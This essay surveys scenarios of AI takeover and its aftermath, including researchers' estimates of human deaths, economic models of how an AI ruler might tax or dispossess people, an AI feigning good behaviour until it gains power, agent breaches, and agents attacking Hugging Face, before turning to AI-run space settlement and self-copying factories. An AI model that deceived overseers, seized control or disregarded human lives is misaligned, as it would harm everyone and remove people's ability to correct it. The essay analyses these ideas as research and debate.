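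It is also unclear whether power would pass to AI or to the people who own it. In the Big AI scenario of Özcan and colleagues, a handful of firms control the technology, and in one ending even governments can't challenge them. A few people would still be in charge, but they would stay in charge only if they could overrule their systems without falling behind competitors, and firms that overruled them often would be at a disadvantage.

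By late 2026 the debate also covered humans deliberately handing power to AI. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz opposes giving AI control of the future but expects strong pressure to do so once a superintelligence exists, even one that shares human aims. He complains that people who reject a handover have not said what they would do instead.

### AI as a normal technology

The most developed case against all of these scenarios is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" to compare it with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people stayed in control.

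"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of new AI methods from the building of products, and both from the slow adoption of those products. Rapid invention doesn't make the later stages rapid. Factories took about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Headlines about adoption can also exaggerate how much people use AI. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

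People adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators and insurers add to that caution.

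Their second argument is that an AI doesn't gain power just by outperforming people at some task. Organisations usually want to see a record of reliable work before they give a system a more important job, and an AI that took instructions as literally as the paperclip maker would fail at small tasks long before anyone gave it a factory. They expect much human work to shift to supervising AI, and they want safeguards that don't depend on the AI having good values, such as audits, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs. They also expect markets and the law to punish recklessness. Among self-driving car companies, for example, Waymo has outlasted less careful rivals.

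This is a strong reply to any scenario in which AI gains control of the economy within months. It is weaker against an AI that deliberately behaves well until it has power, because such an AI would build up the record that organisations look for. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on, and doubt that it would get past many layers of checks. Slow adoption also does little to stop events inside an AI company, which can use a new model the day it finishes training it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI can only learn the abilities that matter in the world by practising there, and that a company can't compress this practice into a few weeks of computing.

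Slow adoption would only delay gradual disempowerment. If people spend the coming decades supervising AI, their continued influence depends on that supervision remaining real and worth paying for. Narayanan and Kapoor believe it can, while Kulveit and his colleagues think competition will gradually weaken it.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay with Kokotajlo and some of his colleagues about their shared views. The two sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI", an AI that could do practically everything people can, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not yet control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. They still disagreed about whether strong AGI was likely to arrive soon.

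The evidence from 2026 is mixed on this. METR's estimate favours Kokotajlo, as does OpenAI's revenue, because customers are unlikely to spend that much on something they don't use. Naam's figures favour Narayanan and Kapoor, as does the AI Futures Project's own observation that general-purpose agents for consumers struggled to catch on in 2025, although AI 2027 had also predicted this.

The institutional checks look less convincing. Several of the summer's breaches happened because testers had left agents with a route to the internet, and denying a system access it doesn't need is one of the most basic precautions Narayanan and Kapoor list. Requirements for independent audits are emerging only slowly in American state laws and agreements with the White House, and present arrangements are far from the standards for bank examiners, according to Mother Jones. Anthropic has promised six METR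 staff access much like that of its own employees, but outside evaluators still get access only if company policy allows it.

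## What an AI in control might do with humans

If an AI or a group of AIs took effectively all power, and people had no realistic way of getting it back, the AI might do almost anything with them, as the range of Tegmark's outcomes suggests. Much would depend on what the AI wanted, how much it would give up by keeping people alive, and whether people still had anything to offer.

### Death as a side effect

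An AI could kill everyone without wanting anyone dead. If its factories and power plants spread across the planet, farmland disappears, waste heat warms the air and the oceans, and people die because they have nowhere left to live. Critch and Tsimerman's story about solar panels on farmland follows roughly this course. This outcome requires machines that run without human workers and an AI whose demand for resources has no natural limit and whose values give it no reason to leave room for people.

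A popular reply is that the solar system is enormous, so an AI could take the rest and leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky answers it in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded). He imagines a superintelligence building a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the Sun that catches all its light. To keep Earth lit, it would have to leave a gap. Sunlight spreads out over a sphere whose radius $d$ is Earth's distance from the Sun, and Earth blocks a disc of radius $r$, so the gap would cost the AI

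$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2}=\frac{(6.4\times10^6)^2}{4\times(1.5\times10^{11})^2}\approx4.5\times10^{-10}$$

of the Sun's output, or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky compares this with the French businessman Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The same fraction of that is about $77. Arnault could spare $77 without noticing, but he won't send it to a stranger merely because he could. He would need to want to, and the size of his fortune says very little about that.

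If an AI wanted to keep people alive, it would need only a small share of the solar system's energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so the bodies of everyone alive use roughly 800 gigawatts in total, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

A superintelligence might not want all the Sun's light. Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips, for example, had little use for it. Yudkowsky replies that a company whose AI settled for a few gigawatts would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one, because AIs that persist at hard problems earn more money. This is a good reason to expect someone to build an ambitious AI, but it is weaker once an AI has taken control, because companies no longer decide what gets built. For that case, Yudkowsky relies on the argument he made to Aaronson and Barak, that an AI with many desires would probably have at least one that is never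 satisfied.

### Whether an AI would pay a small price

Christiano agrees that sparing people would take very little of an AI's resources, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He was replying to *But why would the AI kill us?* by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, which argues that a truly indifferent AI would consume both the Sun's energy and the living world's, since it has no need to choose. Christiano answers that if sparing people takes only a billionth or a trillionth of an AI's resources, even the faintest preference about people outweighs that. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year for the whole species, and people happily spend more than that on protecting the environment or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

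He thinks the AI would lose more from delay. An AI that built as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and keeping Earth habitable might slow it down by about a month. Greenblatt makes a similar guess in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025). Delay matters to an AI that wants to expand far into space because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, but Greenblatt puts the loss from such a short delay at well under a billionth of what the AI could eventually have.

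The dispute is therefore about whether an AI would have that faint preference. Christiano's evidence is that people have it, since they devote well over a millionth of their resources to creatures too weak to help them in return. Evolution was not directed at making people kind, whereas developers deliberately train AIs to treat people well, and train them on human writing. Christiano sees no reason to be confident that AIs will be a million times less kind than people, though he concedes that humanity is a sample of one.

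Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it completely, because the care has to survive as the AI grows more capable and reconsiders its values. He also doubts that an AI that cared slightly would care about actual people. Someone who loves nature might also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and with enough power would change nature until little of the original remained. Similarly, an AI with a mild fondness for something like humans might replace them with an improved version. This second objection seems harder to answer, because everyone could die even if the AI had the slight kindness Christiano suggests.

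Greenblatt points out that an AI that cares slightly about people might also fail to spare them for more ordinary reasons. It might be impatient. If it values resources gained a year from now 10% less, a month's delay reduces the value of everything it expects to gain by nearly 1%, compared with less than a billionth for a patient AI. It might be racing other AIs and unable to risk any delay. Or it might never get round to sparing people, just as large organisations rarely get round to very small, cheap aims unrelated to their main business.

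### Killing people to win or to stay in power

An AI may also kill people because of the threat they could pose. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and Soares argues that killing everyone would be easier than guarding against this forever. A commenter on his post replied that several superintelligent guards per person would use few of an AI economy's resources compared with feeding the people. An AI could presumably also confiscate the chip factories.

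That reply works for an AI that has already won completely. A weaker one might threaten cities and carry out the threats, or release a pandemic because it had no surer way to win. Greenblatt notes that it might instead hold back to keep its human allies. Christiano considers war between powerful AIs the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover. A few days' delay would barely affect AIs as a whole, but it could make one of them lose the war, and an AI fighting for survival may seize whatever people are living on.

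Greenblatt combined the causes in what he calls "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative subject. He guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average and the chance of extinction would be about 25%.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A large share of people die in about 25% of cases |
| The takeover itself, including securing power afterwards | 5%, if industry hasn't already caused extinction | About 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |
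| An AI that wants people dead or drastically altered | 4% | Many people die in about 8% of cases |

Everyone dies in the 25% of cases that end in extinction, and about 35% of people die in the rest, so the average share of people who die is $0.25+0.75\times0.35\approx0.51$.

The figure for industrial expansion depends mostly on one guess. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either from its own values or because someone else rewards it for doing so. He starts with a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough, so people survive the expansion in about $0.85\times0.8=68\%$ of cases. Smaller adjustments raise this to 75%. One reader who found the reasoning sensible put the chance that the AI would care slightly about people at no more than 10–15%. Using 15% in the same calculation reduces their chance of survival from 68% to 12%.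 Nobody has a good way of choosing between 85% and 15%, so the estimates mainly help to show where people disagree.

John-Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, expects an AI takeover to kill 89% of people on average. He thinks an AI would probably kill either hardly anyone or almost everyone, because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. He adds that societies tend to hold up under attack until their armies, hospitals and power grids fail, and then deaths rise steeply. He compares the outcomes to those of plane crashes, most of which kill nobody, while roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

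The comparison with planes isn't very convincing, because a conqueror can stop partway, unlike a crashing plane. Human conquerors have usually killed some people and ruled the rest, but they wanted the survivors' labour and taxes, which an AI with its own machines might not want. Levin's other argument is more worrying. He writes that when present AIs defy people, they have usually lapsed into something like a hallucination or a malicious persona. If the AI in charge were in a similar state, it might not weigh its options at all, so calculations about billionths of the cosmos would give little comfort.

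### Reserves and caretakers

An AI might keep humans because it liked them, much as people kept some horses after cars replaced them. It might also keep humans to study them. Greenblatt and Soares also take seriously the stranger possibility that it would keep humans, or records of their brains, to trade with aliens who cared about them.

An AI might care enough about humans to keep some in a reserve, but not enough to give everyone a good life. A few thousand people might be enough for it to study, and they wouldn't need any freedom. Levin puts a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions in the same category as extinction. Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources, that keeping people alive in shelters would take less than that, and that running copies of their minds on computers would take perhaps only a trillionth. An AI that cares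 only a little has reason to choose the option that uses the fewest resources, but many people wouldn't count being copied as survival.

An AI caretaker would have to value people's welfare highly and also understand it correctly. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots built to serve people and guard them from harm forbid them anything risky, and operate on the brains of those who remain unhappy. The robots are neither hostile nor stupid, but their goal leaves out something people want, and nobody can correct them any more. Voters can remove an elected government with the same failing. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI changes someone into a very different person without informed consent, so he would count the people in some contented worlds as dead.

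### Theft, taxes and payment in advance

All of these outcomes depend on what the AI happens to care about. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) tries to avoid this dependence by considering an AI that gives human welfare no weight at all. The AI wants zinc to make paperclips, people own the zinc, and Thompson asks when the AI would leave them some of it.

He starts with an AI that governments can still punish. It trades honestly as long as people would lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it. He then considers the case without that protection.

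In the next version, several equally strong AIs each rule a territory, and people can move their production from one to another. An AI can seize everything, or it can skim, taking little enough that people stay. Suppose that seizing everything brings in 100 this year but only 20 in each later year, because people leave, while skimming brings in 60 every year. (Thompson uses letters; these numbers are only for illustration.) If the AI values next year's zinc at a fraction $\delta$ of this year's, skimming is at least as good when

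$$\frac{60}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;100+\frac{20\,\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which holds whenever $\delta$ is at least 0.5. At $\delta=0.9$, skimming is worth 600 and seizing everything 280.

The threat to leave works only if somewhere else is better. Thompson assumes that the rival AI steals less, perhaps because it needs less zinc. If the AIs agree on how much to take, or are all equally greedy, people gain nothing by moving. Thompson's AIs compete for people as a source of income, whereas in Christiano's picture, AIs at war may compete for the land people live on. Having several AIs might therefore protect people while the AIs are at peace, but get people killed if the AIs go to war.

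Thompson next considers a single AI that people can't escape. The inequality stays the same, but the AI's later income now falls because people who have lost everything have no incentive to produce more. He takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who observed that a roving bandit steals everything while one who settles down collects taxes and wants his subjects to prosper. The AI would tax people if it was patient enough, and Thompson expects it to be patient because software doesn't age. But an AI that doesn't age could still be impatient if it had a goal with a deadline or expected a rival to overthrow it next year.

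Some researchers want to build AIs that care only about the near future, because such AIs would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire by producing AI rulers that seize everything. Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience make an AI less likely to take over. Both can be right, in which case short-sighted AIs would be less likely to take over, but the aftermath would be worse if they did.

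The last version gives the AI only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. People now move first and produce only what they need to live on. The AI can steal that small amount, ignore people and get its zinc elsewhere, or pay in advance for zinc they haven't yet produced. Suppose buying is worth 50 to the AI, ignoring people 40, and stealing 10. The AI pays in advance if it values a later delivery at 80% or more of an immediate one ($40/50$). Otherwise it ignores people, and they stay poor. Thompson borrows the logic from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

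This threat needs no organised strike, because each person already has good reason not to make things that an AI will steal. Thompson considers this the bleakest of his worlds, yet people can do better in it than under the patient tax collector, since they receive full payment. They do so because he lets them act first here, while in the tax version they have no moves. An AI that could force people to work would deprive them of that first move. Thompson discusses slavery, and argues that a patient owner would feed, heal and educate its slaves where this raised their output. He offers this as a limit on cruelty, but it doesn't protect people who can't work.

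### When people's land is worth more than their work

All of Thompson's protections except punishment depend on people producing something the AI wants and can't get more cheaply another way. He defends this assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose one of the AI's machines can refine 100 kilograms of zinc or do 1,000 units of research in an hour, while a person can refine 1 kilogram or do 1 unit. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to refine a kilogram, it could do 10 units of research, while the person could do only 1 in the time she takes. If the AI gives her 5 units of research for each kilogram, it saves 5 units and she gets five times as much research as she could have done herself. Both could still gain from trading if the machine were at least a million times better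 at both tasks, provided that its lead was larger in research than in zinc.

The calculation leaves out the land needed to grow her food. Working eight hours a day, she supplies 8 kilograms of zinc, worth at most 80 units of research to the AI even if it pays her nothing. Suppose that the same field, covered in solar panels, would power one more machine for one hour a day, which is worth 1,000 units. The AI would then gain far more by using the field for power than by trading with her, whatever terms she offered.

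The assumption about the field is plausible. Crops turn less than 1% of the sunlight that falls on them into food energy, while ordinary solar panels turn about 20% into electricity. Land that supplies one person with 100 watts of food energy could therefore supply more than 2,000 watts of electricity. Whether that electricity is worth more than a person's work depends on how much an AI can do with it, which would increase as its hardware improved.

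The principle of comparative advantage compares trading with being left alone. One objection in the online discussion *Comparative Advantage and AI* is that the principle doesn't rule out one side doing better still by killing the other and taking what it has. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Native Americans, whose labour wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land. As someone in the discussion objects, Europeans did trade a great deal with Native Americans, especially for furs, but in many places they took the land anyway once they wanted it for farming.

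People could starve even if nobody broke the law. If the woman in the example rents her field, the AI can outbid her for it, since she earns at most 80 units and the field is worth 1,000. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage does not guarantee people enough jobs or wages above any particular level. It gives the example of horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

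*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues against comparing people to horses because people can learn new trades, AI is an imperfect substitute for them, and they own the wealth that automation creates, which they will spend on things people want. Ownership seems to be the important part. If a woman owns her field and the law protects her, she can turn down an AI's offer and still feed herself, whereas horses never owned their pasture. But after a takeover the AI decides whether to enforce her title, so she can't rely on that protection when she needs it.

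Adding the land to Thompson's model also changes the effect of patience. Suppose the AI can clear people off the land. This costs it 500 and a year's income, but its own machines then produce 100 a year on the same ground. At $\delta=0.9$, taxing people is worth 600 and clearing them off is worth 400, so they stay. At $\delta=0.95$, taxing is worth 1,200 and clearing is worth 1,400, so the more patient AI removes them because it gives more weight to the later income.

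In his conclusion, Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them by polluting, and suggests that they could pay it to stop. It isn't clear what they would pay with if the AI has no use for anything they make or own. One participant in *Comparative Advantage and AI* remarks that without leverage over the AI, people might bargain for no more than a painless death.

### Moral regard for the makers

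An AI that needed nothing from people might still treat them decently because it thought this was right. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) asks how a sentient superintelligence, one that has experiences of its own, might judge its makers. He proposes eight principles it might hold and gives his confidence in each, but says he has no empirical evidence for them.

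| Principle | What it could mean for people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Treat weaker beings as you hope your successors will treat you | Good treatment | High |
| Protect beings that might be sentient | Protection from needless suffering | High |
| Preserve other species in case they have something irreplaceable | Survival, perhaps in a reserve | High |
| Make finer moral distinctions | Judgement as individuals | High |
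| Differ more widely in morals than people do | Better and worse rulers than any human | High |
| Put your own kind's needs first | Fewer rights and resources | High |
| Become more moral as sentience grows | Compassion and forgiveness | Low |
| Favour your own family | Privilege for the makers | Low |

The last row covers gratitude towards creators. Van Belle suspects that care for parents and children comes from evolution and human society, so an AI would have no particular reason to share it. People probably couldn't claim special treatment for having built it. He thinks an AI might still judge how they built it, and he drafts a scorecard with good marks for investment and infrastructure and bad marks for using AI in war and governing it poorly.

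The first principle, which he calls "recurprocity", is the most interesting because it gives even a selfish AI a motive to treat people well. An AI that expects to be replaced by a stronger one might be kind to people in the hope of similar treatment. But its kindness would influence its successor only if it served as an example or if the two AIs reasoned alike. An AI that designs its own successor, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027, has a more direct way to secure good treatment.

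Van Belle also assumes that a sentient superintelligence would act on its moral beliefs. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a sincere moral judgement necessarily motivates the person who makes it. Even if it does, the motivation may be too weak to outweigh other motives. Leonard Dung argued in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that neither great intelligence nor a true moral theory would guarantee good goals. An AI could also know what people call wrong the way a historian knows what the Aztecs thought their gods required, without being motivated to act on it.

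Human treatment of weaker species shows how far behaviour can differ from moral belief. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors and found that 60% of the ethicists thought it bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet the ethicists were not detectably less likely than those professors to have eaten such meat at their last evening meal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face similarly went ahead despite recognising that the attack was unethical.

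People wouldn't necessarily be safe even with an AI that always did what it thought right, because it might reach conclusions they would hate. It could decide that the interests of farm animals outweigh those of the people who eat them, or that the resources one person uses would support many happier minds. Van Belle's principle about putting one's own kind first could also lead an AI to such conclusions, and he is as confident in it as in his kinder principles.

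## AI as builder of settlements on other worlds

In the settlement scenarios, AI works for its makers throughout and never takes power from people, though it might go where they can't easily follow. A rocket lands a small set of AI-run machines on the Moon or Mars. They use local rock and ice to make solar panels, more machines and eventually shelters, so that people arrive to find air, power and somewhere to live. In some versions, self-replicating probes also travel to other stars.

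For AI to build settlements on other worlds, machines have to build reliably in places nobody has visited, and a factory has to make most of its own parts. The AI also has to keep serving its makers when they are too far away to supervise it closely. The first two conditions are mostly engineering problems, which engineers have partly solved on paper.

### Why machines would go first

An astronaut consumes roughly 5 kilograms of food, oxygen and drinking water a day, or about 4.5 tonnes on a 900-day expedition to Mars without recycling. The astronaut also needs a pressurised cabin and a way home, while a machine needs power and spare parts and doesn't have to return.

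Radiation is another difficulty. Measurements from an instrument that flew to Mars with NASA's Curiosity rover suggest that astronauts would receive about 660 millisieverts on the journey there and back, not counting time on the surface. NASA's career limit for astronauts is 600. Radiation also damages computers. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) puts the performance of spacecraft computers at about a hundredth of that of processors on the ground, and lists radiation protection for an AI among the problems that researchers have neglected.

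Distance matters most for travel to other stars. At a tenth of the speed of light, much faster than any present spacecraft, reaching the nearest star system would take more than 40 years. A crew would have to eat and get along throughout the trip, while a computer could be switched off. Even on Mars, a machine has to handle some unexpected events without help from Earth because radio messages take minutes to arrive.

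A machine as capable as a person might not be lighter to send to another star. In *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, Hein (2016) estimates that carrying one person there would take around 100 tonnes, including the habitat. Hein and Baxter estimate that a probe with the computing power of a human brain would weigh 260 tonnes in the 2050s. The computer accounts for only 40 tonnes, while the solar cells and radiators weigh 100 tonnes each, because the computer needs about 100 megawatts and can shed heat in space only by radiating it. The probe would therefore weigh as much as two or three passengers with their habitat, though so few people couldn't found a colony by themselves.

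That estimate is very rough. It assumes that computing power per kilogram will grow 100,000-fold by 2050, which may be far too hopeful. It also assumes that matching a brain takes $10^{20}$ operations a second, whereas the philosopher Joe Carlsmith concluded in 2020 that $10^{15}$ was more likely than not to be enough. If computing power grows less than assumed, the mass would be higher than estimated, but if matching a brain takes fewer operations, it would be lower.

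### Four kinds of probe

Hein and Baxter sort AI probes into four types by purpose. An Explorer carries out a science programme that people wrote before launch, much as planetary spacecraft do now, and can make spare parts from a stored design. An Ambassador would meet an alien civilisation on humanity's behalf, under rules such as not revealing Earth's location to a hostile one. The other two types, the Philosopher and the Founder, matter more for settlement.

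A Philosopher sets its own goals. It observes its surroundings, forms hypotheses, tests them and decides what to study next, within limits its makers set, such as not contaminating a world that might have life. It could also build smaller probes, or copies of itself, from local material. Because such an AI has to learn from things nobody anticipated, Hein and Baxter suggest basing it on a Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. This machine rewrites part of its own program only after proving that the change would bring it more reward over its lifetime.

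The required proof guarantees only that the new program does better by the machine's own standard at the time. The makers might not approve of the result, and the machine can rewrite the standard too. Hein and Baxter acknowledge that nobody knows how to make sure such a machine won't take harmful actions. Building one may also be impractical, because useful proofs about a complicated program in an unfamiliar world would be extremely hard to find.

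A Founder at least builds a habitat ready for people at its destination, and at most alters the climate of a whole planet. People could get there in three ways. They could travel, at enormous expense, on a world ship, a vessel big enough for a whole community to live aboard. The probe could carry frozen embryos or other genetic material. Or people on Earth could transmit genetic data, which machines at the destination would use to make DNA and then living cells.

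Only small parts of the second and third plans are possible today. Women have given birth to babies from embryos frozen for about 30 years, and researchers have built a machine that makes DNA from digital data, though very inefficiently. Nobody has grown a human embryo to birth outside a body. The settlers would also need the microbes that live in and on people, and Hein and Baxter note that scientists don't yet have a good understanding of how these develop in each person.

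The Founder would then have to raise the first children without any adults. Hein and Baxter describe a proposal to use androids with expert software and good language skills as parents, which they call perhaps optimistic. They also discuss a thought experiment about infants who grow up with no adult contact. Some culture might arise unaided, since a group of deaf children in Nicaragua developed their own sign language in the 1970s. But the palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall predicted that the infants in the thought experiment would develop abnormally and die out.

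Children in Romanian orphanages who had food and shelter but little individual attention fell behind in intelligence and emotional development, and those whom researchers placed with foster families partly caught up. This is evidence that children need attentive carers, but it does not show whether a machine could be one.

A successful Founder would have more influence over its people than almost any ruler, because it would shape what the whole first generation believed. Hein and Baxter question whether it would be right to instil a particular religion or political outlook, though parents and teachers do this all the time. They also point out that children given little guidance would be shaped by their odd surroundings. In James Hogan's novel *Voyage from Yesteryear*, robots raise the first settlers and give them whatever they need, and generations later nobody has thought to restrict the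 supply of anything.

Hein and Baxter are not entirely consistent about how capable a Founder's AI must be. They write that most missions need only narrow systems that do specific tasks very well, yet they expect building a colony to take a broad range of abilities at or above the human level. The second view seems more plausible, because an ecosystem can fail in ways that nobody trained a narrow system to handle.­

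### How a factory could copy itself

A Founder would probably have to multiply its equipment before it could build anything as large as a colony. The classic design comes from a NASA summer study held in 1980, whose proceedings Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, edited. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe its plan for a "seed" factory on the Moon that weighs 100 tonnes, measures 120 metres across and makes its own weight in new machinery every year. The engineer Alex Ellery has since developed a different version for asteroids, which Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, sets out. Both follow roughly the same steps:

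1. **Mining.** Robots dig up soil or rock and carry it to the factory. On the Moon they would dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and fill its inner edge with waste, so that the factory could expand over it.
2. **Refining.** Machines separate the minerals and extract metals, silicon and other materials. Ellery would put metal oxides in molten calcium chloride at 900–1,000 °C and use an electric current to remove the oxygen. The process doesn't use up the salt.
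3. **Making parts.** The NASA design casts parts in moulds and finishes them with lasers. Ellery relies mainly on 3D printing.
4. **Assembly.** Robots fit the parts together, inspect the result and put the new machines to work.
5. **Copying the control software.** The old factory loads its instructions into the new one's computer and starts it.

The last step follows a scheme that the mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1940s. A self-copying machine first follows its instructions to build a new machine, then copies the instructions into it. If it skipped the copying, the new machine would work but couldn't reproduce.

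Copying the software is far easier than making the computer that reads it. Freitas and Zachary put a full description of the seed at 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick, but chip factories need extremely pure materials and very precise machinery.

Engineers call a factory "closed" if it can supply all the matter, energy and information that a copy of itself requires. For materials, the question is how much soil the factory must process. Freitas and Zachary calculate this for each element as

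$$R=\frac{O}{E\times I},$$

where $O$ is the element's share of the finished machine, $I$ its share of the soil and $E$ the fraction of it that the factory manages to extract. Suppose copper makes up 1% of the machine and ten parts per million of the soil, which is roughly right for the Moon, and the factory extracts half of it. Then $R=0.01/(0.5\times0.00001)=2{,}000$, so a 100-tonne copy would take 200,000 tonnes of soil. A designer would do better to make the wiring from aluminium, which is plentiful there.

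The parts list raises a similar problem, because a machine that makes one part has other parts of its own, which need more machines to make them. If a factory has 1,000 kinds of part and making each kind introduces half a new kind on average, the full list has $1{,}000/(1-0.5)=2{,}000$ kinds. At 0.9 new kinds it grows to 10,000, and at one or more it never ends. Industry on Earth shows that the list can end, since people make all its machines with other machines, but nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set could be.

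Ellery tries to keep the list short. He argues that a factory able to make electric motors and electronics could make nearly everything else, because robots, drills and printers are mostly motors in different arrangements. He proposes vacuum tubes for the electronics. These are the bulky switches that computers used before transistors, and making them takes only a handful of materials and far less demanding conditions than making chips.

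His experiments have achieved less than his paper's title implies. His group has 3D-printed parts for a working prototype motor, but the motor has wound coils and still needs some assembly by hand. The group has also poured molten aluminium onto silicone plastic, a step towards printing both together, and used an earlier motor to unfold a pair of hinged panels. It had not yet printed a vacuum tube. A useful computer would need a great many tubes, so a factory that used them instead of chips might have a control system too weak to run it.

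### The arithmetic of growth

The appeal of self-copying is that it compounds. If a 100-tonne factory doubles every year, its mass after ten years is

$$100\times2^{10}=102{,}400\text{ tonnes}.$$

Freitas and Zachary give a higher figure, about a million tonnes of output a year after ten years. They assume that every finished factory immediately helps to build the next, so that the first copy takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on. This gives about 12,400 copies in ten years, or 1.2 million tonnes. It also requires thousands of factories to work on one copy without interfering with one another, so simple doubling seems the safer assumption.

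Both results depend heavily on the assumption that the factory takes one year to copy itself. Freitas and Zachary chose that figure as a trial value, then checked that their rough estimates of mass and power were consistent with it. If each doubling took five years, the factory would weigh only 400 tonnes after ten years. An interstellar version that Freitas designed in 1980 would have needed 500 years per copy, mainly because it was slow to gather fuel.

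Even simple doubling can't continue for long. If each copy covers as much ground as the first, the complex would cover the area of a disc nearly 4 kilometres wide after ten doublings, and more than the whole surface of the Moon after thirty-two. A factory that digs only around its edge would slow down much sooner, because its area grows faster than its edge. Freitas and Zachary suggest reorganising the interior or sending new seeds elsewhere.

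Imports may be a tighter limit. Freitas and Zachary report studies in which space factories could make 90–96% of their own mass, leaving "vitamin parts" such as microelectronics and ball bearings to come from Earth. Those factories were not meant to copy themselves, so 96% may be optimistic here. If 4% of each copy must come from Earth, then a thousand copies need

$$1{,}000\times100\times0.04=4{,}000\text{ tonnes}$$

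of imports. This is far better than shipping 100,000 tonnes of finished factory, but it undermines the exponential growth. In the tenth year alone the factory would make 512 copies and need 2,048 tonnes of parts, about 20 times the mass of the original seed. If rockets could deliver only 100 tonnes a year, it could make 25 copies a year however many factories it had.

A later proposal, *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017), starts from this limit. People would land as little as 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years and operate it remotely at first. Early machines would make only crude parts for their successors, and later ones would make more until the industry could supply itself. In the model, the industry ends up with between 156 and 40,000 tonnes of equipment, depending on how fast manufacturing goes. The plan could still be useful if it stopped halfway, whereas a fully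 automatic seed missing one vital part may produce nothing.

NASA never built the lunar factory. The journal article *Advanced automation for space missions* describes the study as an assessment of the technology that would have to be developed to make such missions feasible by the end of the twentieth century. Self-copying factories were still not feasible a quarter of a century after that date, which is a reason to be cautious about Ellery's word "imminent".

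### From Mercury to other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) apply the same compounding on a much larger scale. They ask whether aliens from other galaxies could have reached ours by now, using humanity as a worked example. They assume people will eventually be able to automate any task and copy anything nature does.

Their plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and throw material into orbit, where other machines turn it into solar collectors that beam back energy for more mining. If it takes five years to turn mined material into a working collector, the machines dismantle Mercury in 31 years, with most of the planet removed in the last four. The collectors then form a Dyson sphere that captures a third of the Sun's output, and electromagnetic guns use that energy to launch probes towards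 every galaxy within reach.

The "six hours" comes from probes that leave at 80% of the speed of light and slow down with fusion rockets. There are two for each of 762 million galaxies, 1.52 billion in all, and each needs $9\times10^{20}$ joules. The Sun gives off $3.8\times10^{26}$ watts, and half the captured energy is lost in the launch, so the time required is

$$\frac{1.52\times10^{9}\times9\times10^{20}}{\tfrac13\times\tfrac12\times3.8\times10^{26}}\approx21{,}600\text{ seconds}=6\text{ hours}.$$

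Armstrong and Sandberg worked out three other cases, and repeated all four for a much heavier payload.

| How the probe slows down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies targeted | Time to collect the energy, 30-gram payload | The same, 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
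| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 99% | 4.13 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The short times depend on a self-copying machine that weighs 30 grams, including its AI. Armstrong and Sandberg defend this weight by pointing to the acorn, which can weigh a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns. But an acorn lands in soil with air and water around it, while their machine would have to start an industry on an asteroid. Nobody has a design for such a machine. If each probe instead carried the 100-tonne lunar seed, the fusion case would take about 2,300 years.

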